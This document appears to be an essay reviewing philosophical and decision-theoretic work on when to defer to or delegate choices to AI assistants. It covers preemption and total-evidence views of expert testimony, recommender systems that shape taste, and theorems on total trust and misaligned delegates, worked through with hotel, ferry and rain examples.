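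You can have good grounds for trusting an AI's competence or its alignment with your interests without having any for the other. Trust in its competence is justified by a good record on similar tasks, such as valid tickets, correct ferry times and budgets kept. This evidence is fairly easy to collect because the failures are easy to see. Trust in its alignment requires evidence of what happens when your interests conflict with someone else's, such as when the hotel that suits you pays no commission and a worse one does. You would want to know how the company makes its money, what it rewards the model for during training, and whether anyone outside the company checks.

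### How far an accurate answer should replace your own reasons

Suppose that an AI assistant is on your side and knows more than you do about some question of fact. You may still have your own opinion, and must decide what to do with it. Philosophers have debated this problem for some time about human experts. On the preemption view, which Linda Zagzebski developed from Joseph Raz's work on authority, the expert's belief *replaces* your own reasons. On the total evidence view, which Jennifer Lackey and others defend, the expert's belief is evidence to weigh with the rest, though perhaps very strong evidence.

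The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose that you and an assistant each judge whether island ferries run on particular days in May. The assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, you are right 70 per cent of the time, and your mistakes are unrelated to its own. You will disagree in 34 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), and when you do, the assistant will be right about 79 per cent of the time (0.27 / 0.34). If you always follow it, you will be right 90 per cent of the time. If you side with yourself in one disagreement out of five, picked at random, you will be right only 86 per cent of the time. Overruling the assistant helps only if you can tell which of its answers are wrong, and if you could do that reliably, you would have little need for it.

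I think the same numbers also give the total evidence view something.

When you and the assistant agree, the chance that you are both right is about 95 per cent (0.63 / 0.66), but when you disagree, the assistant has only a 79 per cent chance of being right. So you should act on the assistant's answer either way, but be less sure of it when you disagree. You might book a cheap fixed ticket at 95 per cent, for example, but pay extra for a flexible one at 79 per cent. If you discard your own opinion when you hear the assistant's answer, you lose this warning. The warning is only useful if the assistant hasn't already taken your opinion into account, because otherwise you would be counting the same evidence twice.

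Critics of preemption also ask about outrageous advice. Suppose a doctor who has always advised you well tells you to take 4,000 pills every hour. If you have set aside your own reasons, you seem to have no grounds to object. Zagzebski answers that you can be surer that the dose is wrong than that the doctor is a reliable guide, so you may stop treating the doctor as an authority. That seems right, but it means you used your own knowledge of pills to decide whether to defer. It also protects you only from advice that strikes you as absurd, not from an assistant that sends you to a slightly worse island.

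### Lange's alternative to preemption

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) extends this debate to AI. Lange borrows Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority, which is roughly someone you correctly believe to be much better placed than you on a subject, and who is able and prepared to help you with it. He thinks some AI systems could qualify, provided that authority depends on reliability and being better placed, not on having beliefs. He uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that the outputs of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. He sees its appeal, since some narrow systems are more accurate than human experts and never get tired, but he rejects it because he thinks the standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine.

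One objection is that no authority has considered everything. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken their own reasons into account. A doctor who notices a rash that doesn't show on the scan might then disregard it.

Another argument against deference is that it can trap people in a corrupt community whose authorities they have learned to trust. People may eventually notice bias or incoherence in a human authority. Lange thinks that AI systems give fewer signs of these problems, because they don't hesitate or express self-doubt, and that they may also influence what else people read.

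He also worries that a doctor who adopts an opaque system's unexplained verdict gives up her own medical reasons and gets none in return. A human expert can usually offer her some reasoning to replace her own.

These objections apply more to a system that outputs a single probability than to a chat assistant, which writes out reasons and sometimes expresses doubt. But this helps only if the doubts appear when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Fluent reasons for choosing a bad hotel could make overtrust worse.

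Lange's alternative is a version of the total evidence view, on which the AI's output contributes to your reasons without replacing them. In practice he gives users a default of deferring, with four exceptions:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
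- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

A traveller should therefore hesitate if an assistant with a good record on city hotels recommends a mountain hut, or if the ferry company's timetable contradicts it. She should also hesitate if she never mentioned that her father can't manage stairs. In that case, Lange's view would allow her either to tell the assistant and ask again, or to weigh the stairs against its recommendation herself.

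He claims three advantages for this approach. It keeps human experts involved, so their skills are less likely to decline. It supports human oversight on grounds of accuracy alone, without appealing to moral or political values. It also explains why it can be reasonable to refuse to defer to an unproven system.

The rule is closer to preemption than Lange suggests. When none of the exceptions applies, the user defers and her own contrary opinion has no effect, whereas in the ferry example it should at least have lowered her confidence. A preemptionist could also accept all four exceptions as conditions for treating something as an authority. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the user keeps thinking about the question while she defers. That matters in practice, because a user who has stopped thinking about it won't notice when an exception applies.

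The rule is also hard for users to follow. A user needs to know what the developer tested the system on to spot a domain mismatch, and she needs some idea of what the system took into account to see that it missed a reason. A radiologist might be able to judge a scan recommendation this way, but someone planning a first trip to Japan probably couldn't judge an itinerary. Lange admits that his account is demanding and that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. A system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to detect the exceptions. He thinks that narrow medical imaging systems come close when they have been through rigorous clinical validation. These requirements put much of the burden on developers, which seems fair.

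His hope about skills is less convincing. If an exception comes up once in five hundred scans, a doctor who defers on the other 499 gets very little practice at reading scans unless she forms her own view of each one before seeing the system's answer. Doing so would maintain her skills but use up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

### Experts and instruments

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that AI cannot currently be an authority in medicine. They hold that doctors get their authority from the scientific method behind medical practice, which is used to find causes and not only accurate correlations. Medical AI uses a different method. They conclude that until medicine finds a way to incorporate it, AI should be one of the tools doctors use, subject to the authority of medical practice.

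The argument that reliable correlations aren't enough to justify deferring to an AI seems stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. Suppose a model predicts that patients on a certain drug will die sooner, and the prediction is accurate because doctors give the drug to the sickest people. The prediction helps a hospital see who is in danger, but a doctor who took it as advice to stop the drug could kill someone. For a patient who wants to know whether a lump is cancer, a correlation that keeps holding up may be enough.

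Boisseau (2026) argues against the popular comparison between AI systems and human experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and that Boisseau's objections fail against this more modest claim. They also suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

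For someone deciding whether to defer to an AI system, calling it an instrument or an expert matters less than the checks that go with each label. People check a thermometer against known temperatures without asking for its reasons. They can check an expert's record too, but they can also ask what her rivals think of her and have her explain her reasoning. If an AI system can be both instrument and expert, users can reasonably demand both kinds of check, and someone still needs to count its errors even when it explains its choices well.

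### Choices that depend on your own values

The right choice sometimes depends on who is choosing, whereas a ferry time or a diagnosis doesn't depend on who is asking. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) asks how far AI can help with such personal choices. He assumes an AI that has no biases and draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, and users who know roughly how accurate it is. If even this AI can't help with some choice, removing bias and error from real systems won't solve the problem.

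Villiger's standard for a rational choice is expected utility. For each option, you multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the option with the highest total. In what he calls easy choices, you could in principle do all of this yourself, and AI makes it faster and more accurate. It can find restaurants you would have missed, look up the risk of a shellfish allergy (he gives roughly 3 per cent), or predict from your past viewing which film you will enjoy. Accepting its suggestion can be rational even if a better film exists, if the likely gain from searching further doesn't justify the effort. Most choices about dinners and holidays seem to be easy ones.

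The philosopher Ruth Chang calls the best options in a hard choice "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Villiger's example is choosing between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. A slightly higher salary in one career probably wouldn't settle the choice for you, as it should if the two were exactly equal. Chang thinks you can settle such a choice by committing, which means making some feature of one option your own reason for choosing it. For example, you might decide that you want to be a person who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. You can also drift into one option without endorsing anything about it.

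Villiger argues that an AI can't commit to an option for you. If you ask ChatGPT which career to choose and simply adopt its answer, your choice doesn't rest on any reason of your own. An AI, like a coin flip, can only choose for someone who is happy to drift into an option without committing to it.

This doesn't rule out taking advice. Villiger agrees that people get many of their reasons from others, and he allows AI the same role. If you recognise a consideration in an AI's text as a reason and endorse it, it becomes yours, even though a language model produced the words. So you can talk a hard choice over with an AI, but you can't delegate it without losing what made committing valuable.

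This matters much less for small choices. Two hotels may also be on a par, but nobody loses much if the assistant picks one. The danger is that a system that learns from behaviour may not distinguish the hotels from the careers. Villiger points out that someone who commits to tennis over football will pick tennis the next time too, exactly as if they had always preferred it.

Transformative choices raise another problem, which Villiger takes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. You can only learn what some experiences are like by having them, and they may also change what you value. Becoming a parent is the usual example. Before you have a child, you don't know how valuable being a parent would be for you, so you can't calculate the expected utility of having one. You also don't know whether to judge by your current values or the ones you would have afterwards.

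A proposed "personalized patient preference predictor" would use a patient's emails and social media posts, together with data on other people, to predict which treatment the patient would want. Villiger argues that a predictor like this faces a dilemma when the choice is transformative, such as whether to become a parent. If it predicts how you would value parenthood from the experience of similar people who had children, it uses their values instead of yours. If it uses only patterns from your own life, the values are yours, but none of them concerns being a parent. For example, the fact that you watch many baby videos can't predict how you would value parenthood without a generalisation from other people.

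One could reply that if a forecast that you will love being a parent is correct, it doesn't matter whose data went into it. This reply has some force, since the 3 per cent figure for shellfish also comes from other people and is still useful evidence about your own risk. Friends reason the same way when they tell you that you would make a good father, so the dilemma isn't specific to machines.

Even an accurate forecast of your future values doesn't determine how much weight they should have. Suppose you now rate a life without children at 8 and a life with them at 4, and a perfect forecast shows that as a parent you would rate them at 3 and 9. You couldn't use more data to decide which pair of ratings to use. Villiger calls this a normative question and concludes that AI can't answer it. An assistant's recommendation would still have to favour one pair, and you might never notice which.

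### Recommendations that change what you like

Villiger also cites the philosopher Sharadin's warning that a system can become better at predicting your preferences either by learning them or by changing them to match its predictions. If you keep watching mediocre recommended films because searching is a nuisance, for example, you may grow fond of that kind of film through exposure alone. You become more satisfied whether the system has learned your preferences or changed them, so you can't tell from your satisfaction which has happened.

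Anthony Cross, in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*, argues more broadly against relying too heavily on platforms such as Spotify and Netflix. He grants that they address a real problem, because there is far more music and film than anyone could sort through. But the most popular recommender systems are designed to maximise engagement, so they favour things that are initially attractive and take little effort. Cross argues that overreliance on them reduces people's aesthetic autonomy, their exploration and the satisfaction they get from art, and that it reshapes their tastes in ways that tie them to the platform.

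A friend can reshape your taste too. Nguyen lost his liking for small-town burgers through a worldly friend, but he could look back and say what he had learned from the change, and the friend had nothing to gain from keeping him at the table. If Cross is right about the incentives, a platform gains from changes in your taste that keep you watching, whether or not you would approve of them. The platform would also steer you away from art that puts most people off at first, such as late Coltrane.

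*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) examines how recommender systems affect people's ability to be authentic. For Brown, authenticity includes understanding yourself and acting on desires you want to have. He criticises recommenders on the second point because they learn mainly from behaviour. He quotes a simplified scoring formula in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like, with deductions for things like clickbait.

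Such behaviour is hard to interpret. Suppose you stop on a video for twelve seconds. You may enjoy such videos, or think them a waste of time and have trouble looking away. You may have hated the video, or your spouse may have started talking to you. The system receives the same twelve seconds in every case. People's phone use is also evidently a poor guide to what they would choose for themselves. Brown also cites an experiment in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. In the experiment, 78 per cent of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day.

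Brown is more hopeful that algorithms can help people understand themselves. He describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to relying on algorithms for knowledge of your own mind. He argues that if you defer to a generalisation about people like you, you give up the job of making up your mind. Brown replies that House didn't defer, because the recommendations only raised a question that she then answered herself. Doyle objects only to pure deference, so he and Brown may not disagree much. Both can accept that an algorithm may prompt you to think about who you are, and neither defends letting it decide.

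Even a prompt can mislead if you don't know the reason for it. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman who keeps seeing content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives. The system may have chosen the content based on little more than her London neighbourhood. By contrast, when Brown's partner asks him whether she should take a new job, he can say that she would make a great manager or halve her commute, and she can decide how much each reason matters to her.

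Brown therefore wants recommenders that explain themselves and that users can control, possibly through conversation. An AI assistant already allows some of this, since you can tell it that you want fewer videos that make you angry. But Brown notes that many users ignore the controls they have, and that control can keep users from finding things they wouldn't have asked for. If House had requested every playlist herself, she might never have seen the ones that made her think.

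### Which of a friend's conditions an AI could meet

None of these philosophers says when an AI may choose for you in place of a friend. Applying their arguments to the conditions for trusting a friend gives a mixed answer, and none of the philosophers has endorsed this application.

An AI could know the subject, and you could have better evidence of this than you have about most friends, because a developer can test the system on thousands of menus, which would be impractical with a friend. But the company can also replace the model overnight, and the good record would then be for a model you no longer use.

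It may also be easier to check whether a machine chooses on the merits, with you in mind. You usually have to guess whether a friend would pass Lopes's test, but a tester can change only the commission that a hotel pays and see whether an assistant's ranking changes, then do the same with how well the hotel suits you. This tests for the behaviour we expect from a sincere friend, regardless of what goes on inside the system. It doesn't establish strong sincerity, because an assistant has never tasted lamb and depends on other people's reports, like the curator who fills the Rococo room on the advice of specialists. Relying on such reports may be good enough for choosing dinner, as long as you know the assistant is doing so.

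Independent evidence of shared taste is harder to get, because an assistant that has read your view of a film may simply be agreeing with you. You can partly fix this by asking in a new conversation that contains none of your opinions, but the problem is harder to fix with a platform that has been recommending films to you for ten years, because its choices have influenced your opinions.

Mutual trust is the hardest condition to carry over from friends to AI assistants. An assistant is easier to criticize than a friend, because you have no reason to spare its feelings when the hotel was awful, but it loses nothing when your holiday goes wrong. Koltonski's argument for deferring to a friend depends on her having considered your interests before she asks you to defer, and on her willingness to defer to you in turn. If an assistant does whatever you tell it, its compliance is no evidence that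 it has considered your interests, because it would have complied either way.

A developer could build an assistant that reminds you of interests you have forgotten and sometimes objects to your plans. If you were choosing a flat, it might point out that the lease forbids pets or that the bedroom faces a nightclub. This might give you much of the protection a friend provides, even if nothing in the system cares about you. But if the last two flats are on a par, one near your sister and one near the sea, neither the assistant nor a friend can make the commitment for you.

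## Mathematical results on when delegation pays

Most delegated choices don't call for the kind of commitment that the two flats do. You only need to know whether you can expect a better result by choosing for yourself or by letting the other party choose. Philosophers and economists have worked out exact conditions under which delegating is better. The simplest conditions cover an expert who wants exactly what you want and differs from you only in beliefs.

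### Deferring as handing over decisions

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with her probabilities instead of yours, while keeping your own payoffs. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney. If you are choosing between a beach hotel and a city hotel, a forecaster supplies the chance of sun, and you supply how much you would enjoy each hotel in sun and in rain.

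You have to decide whether to delegate before you hear the expert's opinion. If you could hear it first, you could combine it with what you already know, which is often better than delegating. So you are comparing your present opinions with hers, whatever hers turn out to be.

In these results, a decision problem is a menu of options whose payoffs depend on how things turn out. You *value* an expert, in a technical sense, if on every menu you expect her choice to be at least as good for you as any option you could pick yourself. This condition is demanding because it covers decisions on every subject, including ones nobody will ever face.

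### Experts who doubt themselves

Older theories of deference compared opinions directly. Under the best-known principle, Reflection, you should adopt an expert's opinions as soon as you learn what they are. This principle fails when the expert might be unsure of her own expertise.

Suppose you want to follow the best food critic in town, whoever that is. You learn that it is Rita, who is herself only 80 per cent sure that she is the best. Under Reflection you should adopt all her opinions, so you should also be only 80 per cent sure that she is the best. But you have just learned that she is, and you can't be both certain of this and only 80 per cent sure of it. You therefore can't follow Reflection if you think that the expert might doubt that she is the expert.

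Some philosophers therefore replaced it with New Reflection, under which you adopt the opinions Rita *would* have if she learned she was the best. This removes the contradiction but puts almost no limit on the opinions Rita has now, which are the ones she would use if she were choosing for you.

Dorst and colleagues give an example in which you satisfy New Reflection but expect to lose by delegating. You think two possibilities, a and b, are equally likely, and you know the expert gives only 20 per cent to whichever is true. Her opinions differ between the two cases, so either of you could work out the truth by learning what her opinions are. You therefore satisfy New Reflection. But if she has to bet a euro for you on a or b, she will pick the wrong one. You expect to lose a euro by delegating and to break even by choosing for yourself.

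An expert can doubt herself and still be worth delegating to. If she assigns 90 per cent probability to a when a is true, and 80 per cent to b when b is true, she is closer to the truth than you are in both cases, so you would rather let her bet for you. A good principle for when to delegate has to allow relying on her but not on an expert who is always wrong.

### Total trust

The condition that Dorst and colleagues arrive at is total trust. On learning that the expert expects a quantity to be at least t, you expect it to be at least t too:

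E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

Here E_π is your own expectation, E(X) is the expert's expectation of X, whatever that turns out to be, and the vertical bar means "given that". Let X be tomorrow's hours of sunshine. If you learn only that the forecaster expects at least six, the condition requires you to expect at least six too, though you might expect seven. Likewise, if you learn only that she expects at most two, you must expect at most two. The "trust" in the name is a relation between two sets of expectations and doesn't include a readiness to feel betrayed.

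Their main theorem is that you totally trust an expert if and only if you value her. One half of the proof shows how to construct a decision you shouldn't delegate from any failure of total trust. Suppose that when the forecaster expects six hours of sun or more, you expect only five. She must choose for you between a deal that pays €1 for each hour of sun and a sure payment of €5.90, and her estimate never falls between 5.90 and 6. She takes the deal whenever she expects at least six hours, and the €5.90 otherwise. On the days she takes the deal, you expect only €5 from it, so you would do better to take the €5.90 every time.

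For the other half, suppose that you totally trust the expert and that she knows her own opinions. For any option on a menu, let X be how much better it turns out to be than the option she chooses. She chooses what she expects to be best, so she never expects X to be above zero. By total trust, you don't either, so you expect letting her choose to be at least as good as taking any option on the menu yourself.

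The argument is longer when the expert doubts herself. She isn't sure what she will choose, so she may expect some option to do better than "whatever the expert chooses". Dorst and colleagues show that if delegating were worse than some option, total trust would fail. In some cases, the expert would expect a gap of at least some positive size between an option and her choice, although you would know that the gap was zero in all those cases.

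A counterexample in the same paper shows that trusting the expert's probability on every yes-or-no question isn't enough. In it, a gamble's payoff (29, −3 or −13) and the expert's opinions both depend on which of three outcomes is true.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Expected payoff of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert's, if outcome 1 is true | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
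| Expert's, if outcome 2 is true | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Expert's, if outcome 3 is true | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On any single question, such as whether outcome 3 is true, you follow the expert as trust requires. For example, if you learn that she gives outcome 3 a probability of at least 45 per cent, your own probability rises to 61 per cent. But she will accept the gamble whichever outcome is true, and you expect to lose 0.26 on it. Real choices usually involve several outcomes with different payoffs, so an adviser who does well on separate yes-or-no questions can still choose badly.

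By a second theorem, you totally trust an expert about a quantity exactly when you expect her estimate to be more accurate than yours on *every* reasonable measure of accuracy. Roughly, a measure is reasonable if people always expect their own honest estimate to score better than any other.

It matters that the theorem requires every measure of accuracy, because a better average score on just one doesn't justify letting an adviser decide. In an example adapted from the paper, you think there is a 20 per cent chance of a ferry strike that would cost you €100. Your adviser puts the chance at 100 per cent when a strike is coming and at 40 per cent when one isn't. By squared error, a standard measure, she is more accurate than you, with an expected error of 0.128 against your 0.16. But if insurance costs €30, she will buy it every time, because even her 40 per cent estimate implies an expected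 loss of €40. By your own estimate, you would be paying €30 to avoid an expected loss of €20.

Dorst and colleagues also work out which self-doubting experts can earn total trust. Rita's opinions must be a mixture of the opinions she would hold if she learned that she was the best critic and the opinions of the other critics she takes seriously. Your own opinions must be a mixture of the candidates' opinions. So Rita can move towards her rivals out of modesty, but not past them. The expert who gives the truth only 20 per cent fails this test. She would give it 100 per cent if she learned that she was the expert, and the other candidate gives it 80 per cent, so no mixture of the two can be below 80 per cent.

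### Trusting an expert on one subject

Total trust also has a local version, for experts you trust in only one domain. Local trust applies the same condition to quantities within that domain, such as tomorrow's weather, and the matching kind of delegation covers decisions whose payoffs depend only on that domain.

*Local Trust*, an online essay based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives the example of a forecaster who only ever gives four forecasts of rain.

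| Forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day in 15 | always |
| 75% | 5 days in 15 | 70% of the time |
| 25% | 6 days in 15 | 25% of the time |
| 0% | 3 days in 15 | never |

Before hearing a forecaster's prediction, you think there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. If you learn that her forecast is at least 75 per cent, you raise your estimate to exactly 75 per cent, so the condition holds. But if you learn that her forecast is exactly 75 per cent, you raise your estimate to only 70 per cent, because she is slightly overconfident on those days, so you trust her about rain without adopting her forecasts.

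Suppose a ticket costs €72 and pays €100 if it rains. On your own you wouldn't buy it, since you expect only €40 back. The forecaster buys it when her forecast is 75 or 100 per cent. You lose €2 on average on the 75 per cent days and gain €28 on the 100 per cent days. Delegating therefore gains you an average of €1.20 per ticket offered (28/15 − 2/3), which is better than deciding alone. You would do better still by hearing her forecast and buying only when it is 100 per cent, which gains €1.87.

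So you can regard someone as better than you on a question and still have something to add, as your opinion about the ferries did in the argument against preemption. But adding it takes time. If you can't look at each forecast before the ticket sells out, letting her decide is the better of your two remaining choices.

The local results are less complete than the global ones. Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust in an expert on a subject is necessary if you should hand over every decision about it, but they only conjecture that total trust is sufficient. Local trust may also cover fewer decisions than it seems to. For example, whether to move a party indoors depends on the rain and on whether the hall has enough chairs, and a weather forecaster knows nothing about the chairs.

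### When the other party wants something else

These results assume that the expert uses your payoffs. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, drop this assumption to study delegation to AI systems. They point out that people often sensibly delegate to others whose interests differ from their own, such as financial advisers who charge fees that their clients would rather not pay.

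They distinguish universal delegation, which is willingness to hand over every decision, from context-specific delegation, which covers only decisions of a stated kind or a likely mix of them. Their Theorem 3.4 concerns the universal kind. You should be willing to hand over every decision to an agent if and only if you would agree with its preferences once you learned exactly what it believes and wants. Whenever you would then strictly prefer one act to another, the agent must strictly prefer it too. It follows that if the agent thinks one event more likely than another, you must then think it at least as likely. The theorem covers agents that always choose what they expect to be best by their own lights, and it rests on four further assumptions:

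- the agent is certain of its own beliefs and preferences;
- if it is indifferent between two acts, you can't rule out that it will pick either one;
- you can combine any two acts into a third, of the form "do the first if such and such is the case, and otherwise the second";
- some act brings about one outcome for certain, another act brings about a second outcome for certain, and you prefer the first outcome.

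The theorem is this strict because of its assumption about combining acts. Suppose you and an assistant agree about every hotel in Lisbon except two. If you knew its exact tastes, you would prefer the quiet one, and it would prefer the one with a rooftop bar. You can then construct a decision whose options differ only if the assistant has those tastes, in which case it chooses between these two hotels. Delegating that decision can only make you worse off, so one disagreement is enough to make universal delegation fail.

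Herrmann and colleagues conclude that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment. The theorem supports this if "universal" means that you lose nothing on any decision, taken one at a time, but it doesn't establish how much you would lose. Someone who hands over a thousand decisions at once may lose a little on ten and gain a lot on the others, and Herrmann and colleagues agree that delegating can be rational in such a case. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to assume that an assistant will suit you in every case, but a much weaker reason not to use one widely.

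Their rain bet shows how a narrower scope helps. You think rain is 50 per cent likely. A ticket pays €100 if it rains, and you don't yet know its price. The agent shares your payoffs and will estimate the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent. You think the agent is extremely underconfident, so you are sure that an estimate of 60 means rain and an estimate of 40 means no rain.

If the ticket costs less than €40, the agent buys it either way, as you would have done. If it costs more than €60, neither of you buys it. At any price in between, the agent buys only when it is going to rain. Delegating is never worse than deciding alone, and at €50, for example, it is worth €25 to you on average, while deciding alone is worth nothing.

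You and the agent still disagree. If you learned that it put the chance of rain at 60 per cent, you would pay €90 for the ticket, and it would refuse. The disagreement does no harm as long as the only decision is whether to buy an ordinary ticket.

The list could also include a €90 ticket that the seller refunds unless the agent's forecast is 60 per cent. You would buy it, since you expect to gain €10 half the time, or €5 on average. The agent would turn it down, so delegating would cost you €5. With this one extra kind of bet on the list, you should no longer delegate every decision.

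### How much misalignment a better-informed agent can make up for

The rain bet involves different beliefs but the same values. To illustrate different values, Herrmann and colleagues describe a closed box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides alone, she always opens it, because the contents are worth 2.00 on average.

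Before choosing, Bob learns one value that the box does *not* hold, so he knows slightly more than Alice. But an opened box is equally likely to be worth 4 more to him than to her, as it would be to an agent on commission, or 3 less, as it would be to an agent who dislikes opening boxes. An unopened box is worth nothing to him in either case.

| Value Bob rules out | Average of the other two | Bob with Alice's values | Bob with +4 for opening | Bob with −3 for opening |
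|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.50 | opens | opens | opens |
| 3 | 1.50 | opens | opens | leaves it shut |
| 8 | −1.00 | leaves it shut | opens | leaves it shut |
| **Alice's expected payoff** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

If Bob shared Alice's values, she would gain 0.33 by delegating. If the two shifts are equally likely, she expects 1.92 from delegating and should decide for herself. The commission makes Bob open every box, which wastes his knowledge, and the chore makes him too cautious.

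Bob doesn't have to be perfectly aligned for Alice to benefit from delegating. Suppose there is some chance that he shares her values, and otherwise he has one of the two shifts at random. Delegating then benefits her as long as the chance that he is shifted is below 80 per cent. A difference in values harms her only where it changes a choice, so small shifts do no harm. If opening were worth half a unit more to Bob than to Alice, he would still make exactly the choices she would want, because no average in the table is close enough to zero for half a unit to matter.

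This helps explain why a commission might matter so much in a hotel search. If one hotel is clearly right for you, a small commission on another won't change an assistant's recommendation. But if fifty hotels are almost equally good, even a tiny commission could decide which one you get, though you would lose little on each booking.

### Reach

An AI assistant may also face different choices than you would. Herrmann and colleagues use the term "reach" for the set of problems that a party can access. An assistant that can check hundreds of small guesthouses has more reach than a traveller with one free evening to search.

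In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values. Both have access to three boxes. The first holds −6, 3 or 9 and is worth 2 on average. The second holds −8, −4 or 12 and is worth 0 on average. The third holds −10, 2 or 3 and is worth less than 0 on average, so both would leave it shut. Bob also has access to a box that holds 1, 2, 3 or 4, worth 2.50 on average, and one that always holds 5.

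If each of them meets one of their available boxes at random, Alice expects 0.67 from choosing alone and 1.90 from delegating. Bob is no better at choosing than she is, so all the gain comes from the two extra boxes. Alice could pay him a fee of up to 1.23 and be no worse off. Herrmann and colleagues note that she could benefit from delegating even if Bob were trying to harm her, provided that the worst he could do with his options was better for her than the best she could do with hers.

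Reach can also make delegation worse. If the two extra boxes held only losses, Bob would leave them shut, but he would spend two fifths of his time on boxes not worth opening, and Alice's expected payoff would drop to 0.40. This happens only because the boxes turn up at random. An assistant that shares your values and can compare all the available hotels loses nothing by seeing bad ones. It does lose if its reach brings it to situations it can't simply decline, such as a fraudulent booking page you would never have visited.

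These figures are expected payoffs. Herrmann and colleagues use a different score for cases that differ in reach, which subtracts gains from losses and counts a missed gain as a loss. Under this score, an agent who passes up a box worth 5 does worse than one who never came across it, although Alice gets nothing in both cases. For someone who cares only about results, expected payoff seems the better measure.

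### Delegating or asking for advice

So far the alternative to delegating has been to decide alone, but you could also ask the other party for advice and then decide. Economists have studied this choice in organisations, where a manager can let a better-informed subordinate decide or ask for a report and then decide herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that the manager does better by delegating, as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty about the situation.

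You are free to ignore advice, but an adviser who wants something different from you has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the right amount for you to spend on a hotel is equally likely to be anything from €100 to €200 a night. A travel agent knows the right amount but always wants you to spend €10 more. If you let him book, you will overspend by €10 every time. If you ask him for the figure instead, he will add €10, and once you learn to subtract €10, he will add €20, and so on until you can't believe any exact figure he gives.

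He can still credibly tell you whether the town is cheap or expensive. Suppose the line between them is €130, and you spend €115 if he says "cheap" and €165 if he says "expensive". When the right amount is exactly €130, he wants you to spend €140, which is equally far from €115 and €165, so he has no reason to lie on either side of the line. You then miss the right amount by €14.50 on average. That is better than spending €150 without asking, which misses by €25 on average, but worse than letting him book. If he wanted you to spend €30 more than the right amount, however, you couldn't believe even "cheap" or "expensive", and you would do best to spend €150 without asking.

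Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto typically makes the manager worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. One likely reason is that an agent who expects a veto proposes what the manager will accept instead of what the agent's information supports. A traveller who insists on approving every booking may therefore get worse proposals as well as lose time.

Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) find in *Accept or Reject* that delegating a simple yes-or-no decision has no advantage over asking for advice when the person deciding has no information of her own and the adviser's bias is small. Both lead to the same decision. The adviser has no figure to inflate, so he recommends a project exactly when he would have accepted it himself, and she follows the recommendation.

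These results assume an adviser who distorts the truth to get his way. An AI assistant could weigh hotels differently from you and still describe them all accurately. If you had good reason to believe it did, you could ask it for the facts and apply your own tastes, losing only time. The case for delegating instead of asking is therefore stronger for an assistant that distorts its advice a little than for one that is honest but has different tastes.

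Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. If a manager signs whatever her subordinate puts in front of her, she has formal authority but he has real authority. In their theory, giving the subordinate more real authority encourages his initiative but reduces the manager's control. Overload and urgency, among other things, affect how much real authority he has.

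*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that help managers decide. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. An assistant could gain the same authority over a traveller who has two minutes to approve one of three itineraries. The argument about initiative applies less well to AI. A subordinate may stop investigating if his boss keeps overruling him, but there is no obvious reason for an AI assistant to search less carefully because the traveller rejected its last five hotel suggestions.

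### What the idealised agents leave out

The conditions in these theorems depend only on your own expectations. If a fraud had thoroughly deceived you, you could totally trust him, and the theorems would then imply that you should delegate to him. Total trust describes how your opinions must fit together if you are to delegate. For that trust to be warranted, you also need evidence that those opinions are well founded.

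The mathematics also assumes that you can put probabilities on what the other party believes and wants. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a user who gets these probabilities wrong. Her best action depends on the situation and on her own taste, and she can delegate to a generative AI system to save the effort of studying the situation. Suppose that effort would lower her payoff by 4 units, and the mismatch between the system's taste and hers would lower it by 9. If she thinks the mismatch would lower it by only 1, she will correctly conclude from that mistaken belief that she should delegate, and end up 5 units worse off than if she had studied the situation herself.

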